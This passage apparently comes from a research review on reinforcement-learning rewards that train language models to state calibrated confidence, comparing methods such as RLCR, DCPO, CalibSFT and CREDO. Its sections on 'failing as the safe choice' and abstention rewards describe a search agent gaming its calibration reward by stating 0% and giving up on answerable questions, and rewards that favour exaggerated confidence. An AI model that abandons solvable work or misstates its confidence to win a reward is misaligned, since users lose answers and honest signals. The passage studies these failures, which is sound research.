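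DCPO avoids this by applying separate rewards to separate tokens. The reasoning and answer get the usual right-or-wrong reward. The confidence figure gets a higher reward the closer it is to the average of the attempt's own outcome and its whole group's accuracy. An experiment by Ma and colleagues is better evidence for separating the rewards than the proof is. When they combined the two rewards again, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258.

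The choice of target also mattered. A version that kept the rewards separate but used each attempt's own outcome as the target, without the group's accuracy, still lost about 2 points of accuracy.

DCPO's confidence reward also has a flaw that may explain its weaker calibration in the second test. If 60% of a group's attempts are right and the model can't tell which ones, the target is 80% for right attempts and 30% for wrong ones. The average distance from the target is then 0.24 if the model states 60%, but 0.20 if it states 80%. The reward therefore favors exaggeration, because absolute distance, unlike squared distance, isn't a proper score for this purpose. The flaw matters little when the model can tell its right attempts from its wrong ones, or when nearly all attempts at a question have the same result.

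### When failing becomes the safe choice

The largest loss of accuracy was in search agents. Xuan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter agent with RLCR, and its accuracy on Natural Questions was 22.3%, compared with 43.1% for the agent trained without a calibration term. The RLCR agent was very well calibrated, however, with an ECE of 0.091.

The paper's figures suggest that the agent achieved this by stating only 0% or 100% confidence. On all three test sets, its ECE and Brier score were identical to three decimal places, as they would be if it used only those two values. Together with its AUROC of 0.941, these scores imply that it stated 100% on about 31% of Natural Questions and got 71% of those right, and that it stated 0% on the other 69% and got almost all of them wrong.

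The agent had in effect declined more than two thirds of the questions. On at least 21% of all questions, it failed to find the right answer but the agent trained without a calibration term succeeded.

RLCR makes this possible because, at confidence q, a right answer earns only 2q more than a wrong one, so at 0% confidence both earn the same reward. Once every attempt at a question ends with 0%, the reward no longer trains the model to find the right answer.

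Xuan and colleagues tried two remedies. One gives the Brier score a weight of one third, so that even a right answer with 0% confidence earns 0.67, while a wrong answer never earns more than 0. The other, which they call the margin-separated calibration reward, uses separate weights for right and wrong answers:

reward if right = 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)

reward if wrong = −β₂ × q²

The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, with ECE in brackets.

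| Model | No calibration term | RLCR | Brier score weighted by one third | Margin-separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.1% (0.53) | 22.3% (0.09) | 44.5% (0.31) | 45.5% (0.30) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1% (0.36) | 65.2% (0.22) | 67.7% (0.28) | 69.3% (0.24) |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.7% (0.45) | 28.5% (0.12) | 44.2% (0.27) | 45.5% (0.27) |

Both remedies restored accuracy but left much larger calibration errors than RLCR did. Part of RLCR's good calibration came from questions that the agent had given up on, where it could easily predict that its answer would be wrong. The 7-billion-parameter agent didn't give up on Natural Questions, but its accuracy on a checked subset of SimpleQA was 24.4% with RLCR and 40.7% without a calibration term.

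The margin-separated reward favors honest figures only if its two weights are equal. The confidence that earns the most is

best q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p))

If β₁ is twice β₂, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has the highest expected reward at 75% confidence. The paper allows this because it requires only that both weights be positive. When the weights are equal, the reward is proportional to correctness minus a weighted Brier score. With both at 0.5, it is exactly 1.5 times the reward in the first remedy. The small differences between the last two columns are therefore weak evidence for a new kind of reward, since the improvement came from giving correctness more weight.

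The margin-separated reward reduced the Python agent's ECE by a smaller proportion on harder problems. ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500 and from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024.

### Models that rarely state low confidence

A calibration reward can only reinforce confidence figures that the model writes, and many models rarely write a low one. Damani and colleagues had this problem when they started from a model already trained with a binary reward, because it stated close to 100% confidence almost every time. They rewarded it for a good Brier score and applied the updates only to its analysis and confidence figure, so its answers should not have got worse. ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC reached only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR from the base model. The starting model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, so they contained information about its errors that this training did not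 bring into its stated confidence.

Wang, Luo and colleagues propose a fine-tuning stage, CalibSFT, that widens the range of confidence figures before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace the confidence figure in each one with the average of the question's success rate and that response's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the right ones get 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average confidence equals the 60% success rate.

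In the raw data, 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, so the researchers draw equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns the confidence figures from all the examples but the reasoning only from the correct ones, so it doesn't imitate mistakes. Starting from CalibSFT lowered calibration error and improved discrimination, while accuracy stayed about the same, across 16 sets of questions and five training methods that score confidence, including RLCR and DCPO.

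Damani and colleagues got a similar benefit on mathematics from a much smaller step, fine-tuning the base model on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 before training it with RLCR. AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.78. But accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%, because the model often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer tags. Adding one sentence to the prompt telling the model not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

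Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, doesn't use a written figure at all. They set aside two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculate confidence from the probabilities that the model gives them:

confidence = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low))

This number can take any value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts it directly, so the model doesn't first have to write a better figure by chance. The target is the same mixture that DCPO uses, but the distance from it is squared, which removes the incentive to exaggerate in the earlier example.

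CREDO also gives extra weight to surprising attempts, such as a confident error or an unexpected success, when it trains the answers. In one training run on mathematics, accuracy was 75.3% and ECE was 0.094. Without the extra weight they were 72.1% and 0.122.

The finer scale is useful for filtering answers. If a developer kept only the most confident half of the mathematics answers, 98.6% would be right with CREDO, 95.8% with DCPO, 95.2% with RLCR and 92.7% with the binary reward. CREDO offered 372 possible cut-off points, compared with 15 to 22 for each of the others. But the confidence score comes from inside the model, so users see it only if the developer's software displays it.

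### Paying for "I don't know"

Other rewards target the choice between answering and abstaining. Damani and colleagues tested one such reward, from a family of methods that includes *TruthRL* (2025) and *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025). A right answer scored 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right was above 50%.

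Such a reward could encourage a model to give up too soon. Qwen2.5-7B started with an accuracy of 39.7% on HotpotQA, so on a typical question abstaining initially had a higher expected reward than answering. If every attempt at a question ends in an abstention, the model never learns to answer it. Damani and colleagues warn about this effect, but it did little harm to accuracy in their experiment. When they told the trained model never to abstain, its accuracy was 62.1%, the same as RLCR's. They don't report how often it abstained when it had the choice, so we can't tell whether it refused questions it could have answered.

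The abstention reward did not score stated confidence, but the model's stated confidence still improved slightly. ECE was 0.31 on HotpotQA and 0.35 on other tasks, compared with 0.37 and 0.46 for the binary reward. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.61 on HotpotQA and 0.59 on other tasks. Rewarding a model's choice to answer or abstain can therefore change its stated confidence, although the instruction never to abstain may have contributed.

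Penalizing unnecessary work can also encourage abstention. Xuan and colleagues tested one such method, MASH, which penalizes an agent for searching too much. For the 3-billion-parameter agent on Natural Questions, it lowered ECE only from 0.53 to 0.48. For Qwen3-4B, it raised ECE from 0.45 to 0.54 and cut accuracy from 45.7% to 36.3%.

Adding unanswerable problems to the training data, as in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, teaches a model to refuse without rewarding it for refusing answerable ones.

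### What a successful repair shows about the cause

RLCR shows that a model can learn to give much better confidence estimates when they affect its reward, but not that the binary reward made those estimates bad. Qwen2.5-7B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.53 on HotpotQA before any reinforcement learning, and RLCR reduced it to 0.03. RLCR therefore removed overconfidence that was present before the training blamed for it.

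Bereket and Leskovec's experiment supports a stronger causal conclusion because they removed the suspected cause, group normalization, and left the reward unchanged. RLCR instead adds an incentive that could correct overconfidence from any source, including preference fine-tuning or habits learned from pretraining text. Leng and colleagues come closer to removing a cause, since their corrected reward models target a bias they had measured.

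Fan and colleagues' runs with a binary reward suggest that stated confidence mostly stays where it was. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 70.6% while ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.20. If the model was overconfident throughout, adding accuracy and ECE gives its average confidence, which was about 91% both before and after training. On code, the same calculation gives a fall from 87% to 76%. Neither result shows the rise to near 100% that Damani and colleagues found on HotpotQA.

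RLCR models also practise writing a confidence figure thousands of times, unlike the binary-reward models in Damani and colleagues' experiments. Practice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because it hardly changed the calibration of Hathidara's agent, though that agent didn't improve at its task either.

A more direct test would take a model that RLCR has already calibrated and continue training it with a binary reward, still requiring it to state its confidence after every answer. If its stated confidence climbed back towards 100% while its accuracy stayed the same, something in binary-reward training must push stated confidence up. If its confidence stayed calibrated, or drifted up in some runs and down in others, the binary reward would merely be failing to correct errors in confidence.

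Even if a model's stated confidence becomes perfectly calibrated, its behaviour may not change. RLCR doesn't reward abstention, so a model trained with it can still answer a question when it states only 20% confidence. Someone who reads the answer without the confidence score gets the same guess as before.
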